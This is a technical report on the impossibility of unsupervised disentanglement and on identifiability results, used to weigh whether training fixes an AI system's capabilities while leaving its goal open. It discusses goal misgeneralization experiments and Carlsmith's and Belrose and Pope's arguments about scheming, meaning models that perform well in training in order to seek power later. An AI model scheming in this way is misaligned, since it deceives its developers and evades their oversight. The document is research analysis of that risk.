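# The impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement and the separation of goals from capabilities

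## The question and the ideas it rests on

In machine learning, disentanglement is the attempt to recover the separate properties that produced a set of data. For a collection of photographs, one number might represent the lighting and another the camera angle. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that these properties cannot be determined from data alone; a learner also needs labels or built-in assumptions. AI safety researchers disagree about whether training can give a system skills that carry over to new situations without determining what the system uses them for. The apparent similarity between these problems raises the question of whether a goal is another property that training data cannot determine.

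### A maze with two targets

A small experiment shows what an open goal would look like. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a maze environment called Cheese on a Dish. A simulated mouse starts somewhere on a 13-by-13 grid, with walls on roughly a quarter of the squares. It moves up, down, left or right until it reaches a piece of cheese or a dish, or has taken 128 steps. Reaching the cheese earns one point, discounted over time so that a shorter path is worth more. A neural network controls the mouse, and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) adjusts the network so that it earns more.

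Suppose that in every training maze the cheese sits on the dish. A network that takes the shortest path to the dish then gets the same reward as one that takes the shortest path to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such mazes non-distinguishing, meaning that every way of acting that is optimal for reaching the dish is also optimal for reaching the cheese. Training on these mazes rewards good navigation but provides no signal about which object the network should navigate to.

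The difference shows only when the experimenters move the two apart. When mazes with the two separated made up well under one per cent of training, networks trained in the standard way still found their way around but tended to go to the dish. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) had earlier reported the same pattern in an agent trained to collect a coin and in another trained in a maze where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. The maze agent kept heading for that corner after the cheese had moved.

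The network was rewarded for reaching the cheese, but the rewards did little or nothing to distinguish that goal from reaching the dish, and the format of the network's input helped to steer it towards the dish. The network receives each maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids. One grid marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, but in the main experiments six identical grids marked the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish grid deliberately, to tip the network slightly towards the dish. With a single dish grid, the same training was fairly robust even when separated mazes were rare.

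### The terms

Such a detail creates an *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads a learner to some solutions rather than others that fit its training data equally well. For example, a learner has an inductive bias towards straight lines if it joins a row of dots with a straight line when a curve could also pass through every dot.

A system's *capabilities* are what it can bring about, including its knowledge of the world and its skill at planning. The mouse's main capability is finding a short path through an unfamiliar maze. A system's *goal* is what its capabilities are directed at, which for the mouse is the cheese or the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues equate a goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step based on the state before it, the action taken and the state after it. One reward function might give a point for reaching the cheese, and another a point for reaching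 the dish. This definition works well for the goal the designers intend. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are more careful about the trained network, and write that it behaves "as if" in pursuit of a goal. Part of the dispute is whether there is any further fact about which goal a network has when two reward functions fit everything it has done.

A *factor of variation* is a property that differs from one data point to another and helps to produce each one. For example, if every picture in a set shows one disc on a plain background, and the discs differ only in hue and horizontal position, then those two properties are the factors of variation.

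The learner receives only pixels, not the hue or position themselves. Many models therefore treat each picture as generated from a few hidden values that were drawn first. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity from which a model generates observations. For the discs, it might be a pair of numbers. Latent variables are part of the model, and researchers hope they will correspond to the factors, which are properties of the world.

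A learner's internal description is *disentangled* when a change in one factor changes only one coordinate of the description. For a disc that varies in hue and position, the pair (hue, position) is disentangled. The pair (hue plus position, hue minus position) is *entangled* because recolouring the disc changes both numbers, even though it holds the same information and each pair can be computed from the other. Locatello and colleagues note that the field has no single accepted formal definition of disentanglement, but the various proposals share this idea.

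A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, up to differences that everyone agrees are harmless, such as the order of the coordinates or the units. A coin's probability of heads is identifiable from its tosses, because the share of heads approaches that probability as the number of tosses grows. The widths and heights of a set of rectangles are not identifiable from a list of their areas, however long the list is. Locatello and colleagues prove that hue and position are likewise not identifiable when a learner has only the pictures and no inductive bias. They add that the learner needs a bias toward a particular set of solutions, and that those solutions must describe the process that generated the data. Otherwise, the learner may settle on a wrong answer.

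### The counting argument

*Scheming* is behaving well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the case for expecting it. He gave a subjective probability of about 25 per cent that a model would perform well in training in substantial part as a strategy for getting power later, for itself or for other AIs. His estimate is for a model that is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation, and that developers have trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

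One of the arguments behind the worry is a *counting argument*, an inference from "more of the possible outcomes are of this kind" to "training will probably produce this kind". In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, a bounded stretch of training. A model would score well if it valued the coins themselves, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward. Each of these models needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have any of a very wide range of long-term goals, because whatever it wants, it has a reason to collect coins now so that training leaves its goal alone until it can act on it. (This assumes that the strategy would work, which Carlsmith treats as a separate question.) In that sense, there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other sorts. The conclusion drawn is that, other things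 being equal, training will select a schemer.

The goal is much more ambiguous here than in the maze. The mouse could have been seeking either the cheese or the dish because they were in the same place. A schemer's goal need not coincide with the rewarded one anywhere, because the schemer's reasoning about its own situation leads it to produce the rewarded behavior.

Carlsmith does not rely on this form of the argument, which he calls the strict counting argument. It infers that training will probably produce a schemer because more of the high-scoring models are schemers. That inference makes sense if training picks among individual high-scoring models more or less at random, but he sees no clear reason to believe that it does. A selective process can produce a rare outcome, as when a factory builds cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. He also gives a hypothetical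 example in which there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training could halve the remaining candidates, a hundred extra steps would cancel that advantage, and a hundred steps is not many in a large training run. He is more persuaded by a looser "hazy" version of the argument, which he calls unprincipled and informal. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, so without a strong account of why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantive weight.

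### The reply from overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), mainly with a parody of the counting argument. A network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. A network must compute a fairly specific function to generalize but can do almost anything outside the training set and still overfit, so in that sense more networks overfit than generalize. By the parody's reasoning, training should therefore select a network that overfits, other things being equal.

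Belrose and Pope put numbers to the parody using an experiment from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), in which Caballero and colleagues trained a very small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to add four-digit numbers. Each number has 10,000 possible values, so there are 100 million problems and 19,999 possible sums. There are therefore 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> functions that assign some sum, right or wrong, to every problem, a figure more than 430 million digits long. Training on 992 problems fixes only those 992 answers, which shortens the figure by about 4,267 digits. Among the functions that remain, the share that also gets more than half of the unseen problems right is so small that the software Belrose and Pope used rounded it to zero.

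So if training drew at random from the survivors, no network would ever learn to add. But the networks did generalize to problems outside the training set. Caballero and colleagues plot the error on those problems, which measures how little probability the network gave to the correct digits, rather than the share of right answers. The improvement depends on having enough data, since the error begins to fall much more steeply at around 415 training examples. If the parody's reasoning were right, neither 415 examples nor 992 should make any noticeable difference.

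Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues which shows that networks can represent the bad functions, so we can't leave them out of the count as impossible. Goldstein's group rewarded a network for failing on held-out examples, and found networks with near-perfect training accuracy that did hardly better than chance on new data. Ordinary training had missed these bad solutions, though they were close, in the space of possible parameter settings, to the network it did find, which scored 98.5 per cent.

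Belrose and Pope conclude that both counting arguments rest on the same mistake, a principle of indifference that gives every possible outcome equal probability when nothing seems to favour one over another. They hold that the hazy version fails along with the strict one, because there are also "lots of ways" to overfit, so the same reasoning would have justified worrying about overfitting. They estimate the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

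### What a defender now needs

A schemer is no memorizer. In order to scheme, a system has to understand its training, plan over long periods and cope with situations it has not met, so anyone who expects schemers already expects training to favour skills that generalize. The defender of the counting argument cannot, therefore, go back to treating training as a random draw. What the defender can still say is that the draw is random in one respect. This gives the hypothesis under test: *training has an inductive bias that strongly favours capabilities that generalize, and yet is indifferent among the goals that those capabilities could serve.*

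The wording is a reconstruction from the two arguments, not a quotation. The defender does not strictly need full indifference, since a bias towards goals with short descriptions would also be enough, provided that the developers' intended goal was not among the shortest. In either case, whatever determines the capabilities must not also determine the intended goal.

A comment under Belrose and Pope's essay points out that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters. Someone who counts settings rather than functions would then expect networks to generalize, which weakens the objection from the addition example. That seems right, but a defender of the counting argument still needs a reason to think that goals vary widely among the settings that yield a capable system.

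Carlsmith describes a toy analysis by Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, that has the required shape. Hubinger approximates the complexity of a model's algorithm by a sum:

complexity of the world model + complexity of the optimization procedure + complexity of the goal.

The candidate models share a world model and a procedure, and differ only in the contents of a *goal slot*, a part that holds the model's goal and could be rewritten while the rest kept working. Carlsmith doubts that these parts can be separated so cleanly. Belrose and Pope argue that training would not produce a goal slot, but concede that one, combined with a restricted form of the indifference principle, would break the parallel between scheming and overfitting.

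Under the hypothesis, capability and goal are two factors that can vary separately, and learning determines the capability without determining the goal. Disentanglement research is relevant because it is the best-developed theory of when a learner can separate one factor from another, and its conditions are stated exactly, which is rare in the argument about scheming. However, its theorems do not automatically apply to goals and capabilities, because these are properties of the system that learned from the data, whereas hue and position are properties of the data itself.

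This report examines three views. The first is that training fixes a system's capabilities but leaves its goal open, so accident or some unrelated bias determines the goal. The second is that a system acquires its goal and its capabilities together, from the same data and through the same biases, so whatever makes the capabilities generalize also shapes the goal. The third is that a goal is only a way of describing patterns in behaviour, not a determinate factor, so training has no separate goal to fix or leave open.

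## The proof that data alone cannot separate the factors

The impossibility result has a close precedent in signal processing, where an engineer records several people talking at once with several microphones and wants to recover each voice from the recordings alone. The usual tool is *independent component analysis* (ICA), a family of methods that look for statistically independent hidden signals, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. Whether ICA can succeed depends on how the room mixes the voices.

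### Linear mixtures

In the simplest case, each microphone records a weighted sum. One might pick up 0.8 times the first voice plus 0.3 times the second, and another 0.4 times the first plus 0.9 times the second. The general formula is

x = As,

where s is the list of hidden signals, A is the table of weights and x is the list of recordings. The engineer has only x.

If the signals are Gaussian, meaning that their values follow a bell curve, the engineer cannot recover them. For two independent Gaussian signals with mean 0 and variance 1, how often a pair of values (s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>) occurs depends only on s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>², the squared distance from the origin. A scatter plot of the pairs is therefore a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. The engineer could rotate the hidden signals, rotate the weights the opposite way, and account for the recordings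 equally well. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a second argument, based on counting. Means and covariances (how strongly each pair of recordings varies together) completely determine a Gaussian distribution. For n recordings there are only about n²/2 different covariances, too few to solve for the n² weights.

Other distributions lack this symmetry. Suppose each signal is uniform between −1 and 1, so that the scatter plot is a filled square. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose two coordinates are not independent, because at the top corner the second coordinate is 1.41 and the first has to be 0. An engineer who rotates the plot until its coordinates are independent will end up with an upright square, which recovers the signals apart from their order, sign and scale.

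In 1994, Comon proved the general theorem that the engineer can recover independent signals from a linear mixture if at most one of them is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces the Gaussian condition to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Under that theorem, two weighted sums of the same independent signals can be independent of each other only if every signal that appears in both is Gaussian. So when the signals are not Gaussian, the engineer can recognize a wrong answer because its components depend on each other.

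### Nonlinear mixtures

Disentanglement needs the nonlinear version of the problem, x = f(s), where f can be any smooth function that has an inverse, because a photograph is not a weighted sum of factors like hue and position. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that independence is no longer enough to rule out wrong answers in this version. Unless the engineer limits the possible functions f, there are always infinitely many solutions with independent components, and they differ in more than trivial ways like order and scale.

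One way to build such solutions goes back to the mathematician Georges Darmois in the early 1950s. In a large group of children, taller children tend to be heavier, so height and weight are not independent. But we can replace each child's weight with its percentile among children of exactly the same height. At every height the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so a child's percentile gives no information about height. Height and weight-for-height percentile are therefore independent components, and anyone with a chart of the weight percentiles at each height can compute the original weight from them.

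But it would work just as well to keep the weights and replace each height by its percentile among children of the same weight. One could also start from some combination of the two measurements and take percentiles of whatever remains. Each choice gives an independent pair, and independence provides no reason to prefer any of them. In symbols, for two observed quantities x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, the new component is

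z<sub>2</sub> = P(X<sub>2</sub> ≤ x<sub>2</sub> | X<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>1</sub>),

the probability that the second quantity is at most x<sub>2</sub> given that the first equals x<sub>1</sub>.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, point out an absurd consequence. The construction only rescales the first observed quantity, so by the test of independence the first microphone's jumbled recording would count as one of the original voices. Knowing that the voices are non-Gaussian, or even knowing their exact distributions, doesn't help. The engineer can stretch each false component until it has the same distribution as a real voice, and stretching components one at a time does not make them dependent.

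### The theorem

Locatello and colleagues brought this kind of result to disentanglement. Their theorem concerns a list of d hidden factors, z = (z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>d</sub>), where d is at least 2. The factors vary continuously and are independent, so the probability density of the whole list is a product with one term for each factor:

p(z) = p<sub>1</sub>(z<sub>1</sub>) × p<sub>2</sub>(z<sub>2</sub>) × … × p<sub>d</sub>(z<sub>d</sub>).

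For any such distribution there are infinitely many functions f that map the possible values of z one-to-one onto those same values and satisfy two conditions:

- ∂f<sub>i</sub>(u)/∂u<sub>j</sub> ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point u;
- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u.

Here u is a particular list of factor values, u<sub>j</sub> is its j-th entry, and f<sub>i</sub>(u) is the i-th entry of the relabelled list. The derivative ∂f<sub>i</sub>/∂u<sub>j</sub> measures how fast the i-th new coordinate changes when only the j-th factor changes. Since none of these derivatives is zero, a small change in any one factor changes every new coordinate, and the new description is completely entangled with the old one. ("Almost every" allows for exceptional points with a total probability of zero.)

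In the condition on probabilities, z ≤ u means that no factor exceeds the corresponding entry of u. The condition requires f(z) to have the same joint distribution as z. The new coordinates are therefore independent of one another, like the factors, and each has the same distribution as the factor it replaces.

Two programs that paint coloured discs illustrate why this stops a learner from separating the factors. Program A picks a hue and a horizontal position, independently and uniformly on a scale from 0 to 1, and paints the disc. Program B picks two numbers the same way, but applies the inverse of f to them and uses the results as the hue and position. The inverse of f leaves the distribution unchanged, so B paints every picture exactly as often as A.

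A learner that receives only pictures gets the same data from both programs, so it cannot tell which one made them. Suppose its description has one coordinate for hue and one for position. That description is disentangled if program A made the pictures. If program B made them, changing one of B's numbers changes both the hue and the position, so the same description is entangled. Locatello and colleagues conclude that any description a learner arrives at must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two programs.

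### The proof, with numbers

The proof builds f explicitly, in four steps.

1. Replace each factor by its rank, g<sub>i</sub>(u<sub>i</sub>) = P(z<sub>i</sub> ≤ u<sub>i</sub>). A rank of 0.84 means that the factor takes a lower value 84 per cent of the time. The ranks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each rank by the value that has that rank on the standard bell curve. A rank of 0.50 becomes 0, and a rank of 0.84 becomes 1. Call this function h. The factors are now independent standard Gaussians, and their scatter plot is a round cloud.
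3. Rotate the cloud by multiplying by a matrix A. The matrix must be orthogonal, which means that it preserves distances from the origin, and it must have no zero entries, so that every new coordinate draws on every old one.
4. Undo the function h and then the function g.

The whole function is f(u) = g<sup>−1</sup>(h<sup>−1</sup>(A h(g(u)))).

Rotation does not change the rotationally symmetric distribution produced by step 2, so step 4 receives values with that same distribution. Undoing the first two steps therefore restores the original distribution of the factors. The entanglement comes entirely from A, because the other functions act on one coordinate at a time. By the chain rule, ∂f<sub>i</sub>/∂u<sub>j</sub> is the matrix entry A<sub>ij</sub> multiplied or divided by the slopes of those one-coordinate functions. Neither the entry nor the slopes are zero, except perhaps on a set of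 points with total probability zero.

Infinitely many matrices are suitable. With two factors, any rotation works unless its angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, because those rotations at most swap the coordinates or flip their signs. With three factors, one choice is the matrix with 1/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 everywhere else. Raising one of the three Gaussian values by 1 changes the corresponding new coordinate by 1/3 and the other two by −2/3.

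The arithmetic is easiest for two factors that are standard Gaussians to begin with, because then only the rotation does anything. A turn of 45 degrees gives

w<sub>1</sub> = 0.71(z<sub>1</sub> − z<sub>2</sub>) and w<sub>2</sub> = 0.71(z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>),

where 0.71 is 1/√2, rounded. The point (1, 0) becomes (0.71, 0.71). Raising the first factor from 0 to 1 while the second stays at 0 has moved both new coordinates. Yet each new coordinate still has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, which for Gaussians of this kind is enough to make them independent. These coordinates are the sum and difference from the earlier example of an entangled description, rescaled. Nothing in the distribution of (w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>) marks it as the mixed-up pair. Someone who began with w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> would regard z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> as the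 mixtures.

Uniform factors are a harder test, because rotating a square gives a diamond and the corners reveal the turn. The proof gets around this by reshaping the square into a round cloud before it rotates anything. Here are four discs, with hue and position both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Hue and position | As Gaussian values | After a 45-degree turn | Back on the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
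| (0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.84, 0.50) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.50, 0.84) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| (0.84, 0.84) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0.50, 0.92) |

Recolouring the disc from 0.50 to 0.84 while it stays in the middle moves both new coordinates from 0.50 to 0.76. If the disc sits at 0.84 instead, the same recolouring moves the first coordinate by 0.26 and the second by only 0.16. So the new description is entangled, and the amount of mixing depends on where the disc is. But over many discs the pairs in the last column fill the square as evenly as the pairs in the first. A linear method can only turn or stretch the square, so its errors are visible at the corners, whereas a nonlinear function can bend the square and still leave it evenly filled.

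The idea was not entirely new. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, list the same procedure of mapping to a Gaussian, rotating and mapping back as a well-known obstacle to nonlinear ICA. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the theorem as a slight variation on Darmois's construction, and Locatello and colleagues themselves call the impossibility "perhaps unsurprising". Their stated contribution is the explicit construction of two sets of latent variables that are completely entangled with each other. This turned a known problem about independent signals into a direct objection to the goal of disentanglement research.

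### Why both the model and the data need a bias

No quantity of pictures could show whether program A or program B made them, since both programs produce the same ones. It may well be true that nobody would write B, because hue and position are the obvious properties of a coloured disc and B is just A with a pointless scrambling step in front. But that is a belief about how pictures come about, and it has to come from somewhere other than the pictures. A learner that shares this belief has an inductive bias.

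Locatello and colleagues insist that the bias has to suit the data as well as pick out an answer, and the two programs show why. A learner that always prefers hue and position succeeds on A's pictures and fails on B's, while a learner that prefers B's factors does the reverse. The theorem rules out a bias that works for every possible generator.

Some biases are more plausible than others. Gresele and colleagues observe that the scrambling step in the scrambled generator has to match the distribution of the factors exactly to preserve independence. They think natural processes are rarely so finely tuned, and they turn this idea into a mathematical condition on the generator. Other researchers have found other conditions that restore identifiability, some of which concern the generator while others require extra observations.

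In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) prove that a learner can recover the factors without labels if, among other conditions, each factor changes the picture in a direction at right angles to the changes that the other factors cause. They write that their findings challenge the "prevailing impossibility claims", but the theorem still holds for a learner that makes no such assumption about the generator. They say themselves that the assumption shifts the inductive bias from independent factors to independent effects. Someone who rejects the right-angle condition for a given kind of data still faces the impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues.

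### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not apply to supervised learning. Suppose each picture were labelled with the first number its program had picked. The same disc would be labelled 0.84 if program A had painted it and 0.76 if program B had, so the labelled data would distinguish the two programs. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) explains that more data would not remove the limit on unsupervised learning. Given unlimited labelled examples, even a simple classifier that copies the labels of the most similar examples will converge on the best possible answers, but without labels or a bias, even unlimited pictures do not help.

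The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary generators. Real generators are not arbitrary, so the theorem does not imply that disentanglement will fail on any particular data set. In their commentary, Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem does not account for the structure that real processes may have, and that some models may naturally converge on the true factors rather than a scrambled version of them. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

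The proof also assumes that the factors are independent, which is rarely true outside artificial data. In photographs of faces, for example, hair length and gender tend to go together. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for dependent factors, though they don't prove one. There is good reason to agree with them, because Darmois's construction, as Gresele and colleagues point out, produces independent components whether or not the original signals were independent. Gresele and colleagues conclude that, when the data points are separate draws from a single distribution, no fixed assumption about how the factors are distributed is enough to identify them. A learner could know exactly how often long hair occurs with each gender and still be unable to tell which description of the photographs is right.

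A smaller restriction is that the factors must have a probability density, so they have to vary continuously. With a discrete factor such as "square, ellipse or heart", the ranks in step 1 would jump between values instead of filling the interval, and the proof would not work as written.

The entangled description loses no information, so a learner that uses it can model the collection of pictures just as accurately. But the pictures give the learner no reason to divide that information into one set of coordinates rather than another.

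### Twelve thousand image models

The theorem allows every existing method to work perfectly if its biases happen to suit the data people care about. Locatello and colleagues tested whether the methods had such biases. Their study covered small image models of the late 2010s, so it is now part of the field's history. It was an unusually large comparison at the time, and training the models took the equivalent of about two and a half years on a single graphics processor.

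All the methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has two neural networks. An encoder converts each picture into a short list of numbers, ten in this study, and a decoder redraws the picture from them. Training rewards accurate redrawing and also pushes the distribution of the ten numbers towards independent standard Gaussians. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that using Gaussians makes the problem worse in theory, since it adds the rotation problem of the linear case to the nonlinear one.

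Locatello and colleagues compared six training objectives, each of which adds a term to the basic VAE to encourage disentanglement. The β-VAE and AnnealedVAE limit how much information the ten numbers can carry. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalize statistical dependence among the numbers, and the two versions of DIP-VAE push the correlations between them towards zero. The researchers tried six values of each objective's regularization strength, which is the strength of its added term. They repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights. With seven data sets, this makes 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models. Four of the data sets show simple flat shapes: one on a plain background, one in random colours, one on visual noise and one on patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. The other three show cars, toys and simple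 three-dimensional scenes.

Six metrics scored the results. The mutual information gap, for instance, finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about each true factor. A large gap between the two gives a high score, because it suggests that the factor has a coordinate to itself. All six metrics need the true values of the factors, or access to the program that made the pictures, so a researcher with only unlabelled pictures could not use them.

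The choice of objective explained, on average, 37 per cent of the variance in the scores, which is less than one would expect given how many new objectives the literature proposes. The objective and the regularization strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed. In many cases, differences in the seed were enough for a run with a poor setting to score higher than a run with a good one.

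These averages cover a wide range. For one metric, objective and strength together explained 93 per cent of the variance on the *Scream* pictures but only 4 per cent on the cars, so the 41 per cent is not a general measure of how much the result depends on chance. It does show that two runs with the same data, objective and settings could end in noticeably different descriptions. This is consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it, since a network with a strong enough bias would reach the same description every time, whether or not that description was correct.

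The objectives largely had their intended direct effect. The encoder outputs a probability distribution for each picture, and when the researchers sampled the ten numbers from it, they were close to uncorrelated. However, the standard description of a picture is the average of that distribution, and these averages often became more correlated as the regularization got stronger. Even perfect independence would not have shown that a model had found the true factors, because the scrambled pairs in the last column of the table above are also perfectly independent.

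If some runs come out well and others badly, a practitioner might train many models and keep the best. Without labels, choosing the best requires some other measure of quality. Locatello and colleagues tried obvious ones, such as how accurately the decoder reconstructs the images and the model's score on its own training objective. They found some correlations with the disentanglement scores, but no clear pattern across data sets and metrics.

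They also tested whether settings chosen with labels from one data set would work elsewhere. They picked the objective and strength that scored best on one data set under one metric, then compared a new run using those settings with a model chosen at random. When the data set and metric both stayed the same, the selected settings did at least as well as the random choice in 80.7 per cent of trials. The figure was 62.6 per cent with a different metric on the same data set, 59.3 per cent with the same metric on a different data set, and 54.9 per cent when both changed. Since ties counted as successes, a method with no merit would score at least 50 per cent, so very little of the advantage remained. Selection worked well when the data set and metric stayed the same, but in that case the researcher already has labels for the data. Even with good settings, the result still depends on the random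 seed.

This is the experiment's most useful addition to the theorem. The theorem establishes that some bias is necessary, but not whether the biases of ordinary networks are sufficient. For these networks and pictures they were not reliable, and the researchers could not identify the successful runs from anything they could measure without labels. They acknowledge several limits to this evidence. The pictures were mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors that varied evenly, and all the networks shared one convolutional design (the standard type for images at the time). The researchers did not vary the number of latent variables or try other kinds of data. The study was also not a direct test of the theorem, because some factors took only a few discrete values. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended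 the study to over 14,000 models, eight data sets and seven metrics, and came to the same conclusions. They also found that the metrics differ systematically in what they count as disentangled.

Locatello and colleagues also tested a common reason for wanting disentangled descriptions, that they should let a second learner succeed with fewer examples. They trained simple classifiers to read the true factors off each model's description and divided the accuracy after 100 labelled examples by the accuracy after 10,000, so a ratio near 1 meant that the classifier had needed few examples. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios, though there were exceptions, mainly for two of the metrics on the three-dimensional scenes. On some data sets, the more disentangled models did tend to have higher accuracy overall. The ratio is an imperfect measure, because a description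 that is useless at both sample sizes also gets a ratio near 1, as happened with some of the AnnealedVAE models. Locatello and colleagues also caution that few of their models were reliably disentangled, so a method that used labels to produce better ones might still show the benefit.

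## What makes factors recoverable

The impossibility proof relies on two programs that generate the same images with the same probabilities. A learner can get around the proof by using extra data that the two programs would not generate with the same probabilities, or by making an assumption that rules out one of the programs. Researchers have proved that both approaches can work, though some of their theorems guarantee recovery of every factor and others only of a group of factors.

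### Extra signals

An *auxiliary variable* is an extra observed signal, such as a label or a time index, that shifts the distribution of the latent variables. Suppose two independent factors each follow a standard bell curve, so that rotating their scatter plot by 45 degrees leaves their distribution unchanged. Now suppose the pictures come in two labelled batches. In the first batch, both factors have variance 1. In the second, one factor has variance 4 and the other still has variance 1. The covariance of the two rotated coordinates is half the difference between the factors' variances, which is 0 in the first batch and ½(4 − 1) = 1.5 in the second. A learner that looks for coordinates that are independent within every batch can therefore reject the rotated pair.

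Two batches are enough to expose this turn, but a nonlinear function can scramble the factors in many other ways. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, worked out how much variety a learner needs. In their model, the observations are x = f(s), where f is any smooth function with a smooth inverse and s is a list of n hidden components. For any given value of the auxiliary variable u, the components are independent of one another:

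log p(s | u) = q<sub>1</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>, u) + … + q<sub>n</sub>(s<sub>n</sub>, u).

Each q<sub>i</sub> is the logarithm of one component's density, which changes with u. For n components, the theorem requires at least 2n + 1 values of u (five for two components, 21 for ten), and their effects must be sufficiently different. For each value of u, the slopes and curvatures of all the q<sub>i</sub> form a list of 2n numbers. Subtracting the list for one reference value from each of the others leaves 2n lists, none of which may be a weighted sum of the rest. Given unlimited data, a learner can then recover the components, up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each.

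The learning method trains a network to distinguish genuine pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled. The network's score for a pair has to be a sum of terms, each combining u with a single hidden feature of x, and with unlimited data those features are the components. The variable u can be, for example, the time, the recent past of a signal, a class label, or the sound that accompanies an image. The paper describes its requirement of variety as the only assumption in the theorem that is neither weak nor natural.

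Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, applied the idea to the VAE. In their identifiable VAE, the model's assumed distribution of the latent variables depends on u. If there are n latent variables and u controls k features of each one's distribution, the theorem requires nk + 1 sufficiently different values of u. For two latent variables whose means and variances both depend on u, k is 2 and the learner again needs five values.

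However, if the latent variables are Gaussian and u shifts only their means, the learner still cannot determine the rotation. Each batch is then a round cloud with its own centre. Rotating all the clouds together about the origin gives another set of round clouds with different centres, which accounts for the data equally well. So besides carrying information about the factors, the label has to change their distributions in a way that makes a rotation detectable.

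Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five latent variables and 40 time segments. The average correlation between the recovered and true variables was above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two of its disentangling variants failed to recover the true variables. An older method trains a network to identify which segment each observation came from. When the researchers built data in which one observed variable was enough to identify the segment, that network classified accurately without separating the latent variables. This result is consistent with the older method's theory, which concerns unlimited data, but it means that accurate classification doesn't show that a network has found the factors.

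It is less clear how much data is enough. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026) derives a required sample size that grows in proportion to the number of latent variables, shrinks as the auxiliary variable becomes more informative, and quadruples when the permitted error halves. Jiang's simulations matched the first two relationships, but more data hardly reduced the error, which Jiang attributes to the limits of ordinary network training.

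### Pairs that share some factors

Labels are often unavailable, but a learner may have pairs of pictures that share something. A common training method creates such pairs by randomly cropping or recolouring a photograph, then trains a network to give both versions similar descriptions. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) gives the theory of what such a network recovers.

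The latent variables consist of *content*, which is the same in both pictures of a pair, and *style*, which may differ. With content c and styles s and s̃, the two pictures are x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃). The factors need not be independent, and content may influence style, as when an animal's species affects its colour.

The theorems guarantee that the learner identifies the content as a block, meaning that its description ĉ equals h(c) for some invertible function h. The description therefore holds all the information in the content c and depends on nothing else. But h may mix the content factors. Suppose each picture shows a rectangle, with width and height as the content and hue as the style. The learner's two coordinates won't depend on hue and will determine the width and height, but they might be the sum and difference of width and height.

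The version closest to practice concerns a network g that minimizes

E[‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖²] − H(g(x)).

The first term is the average squared distance between the descriptions of the two pictures. The second is the entropy, which measures how evenly the descriptions spread over the available range. Without the entropy term, the network could reach a distance of zero by describing every picture identically.

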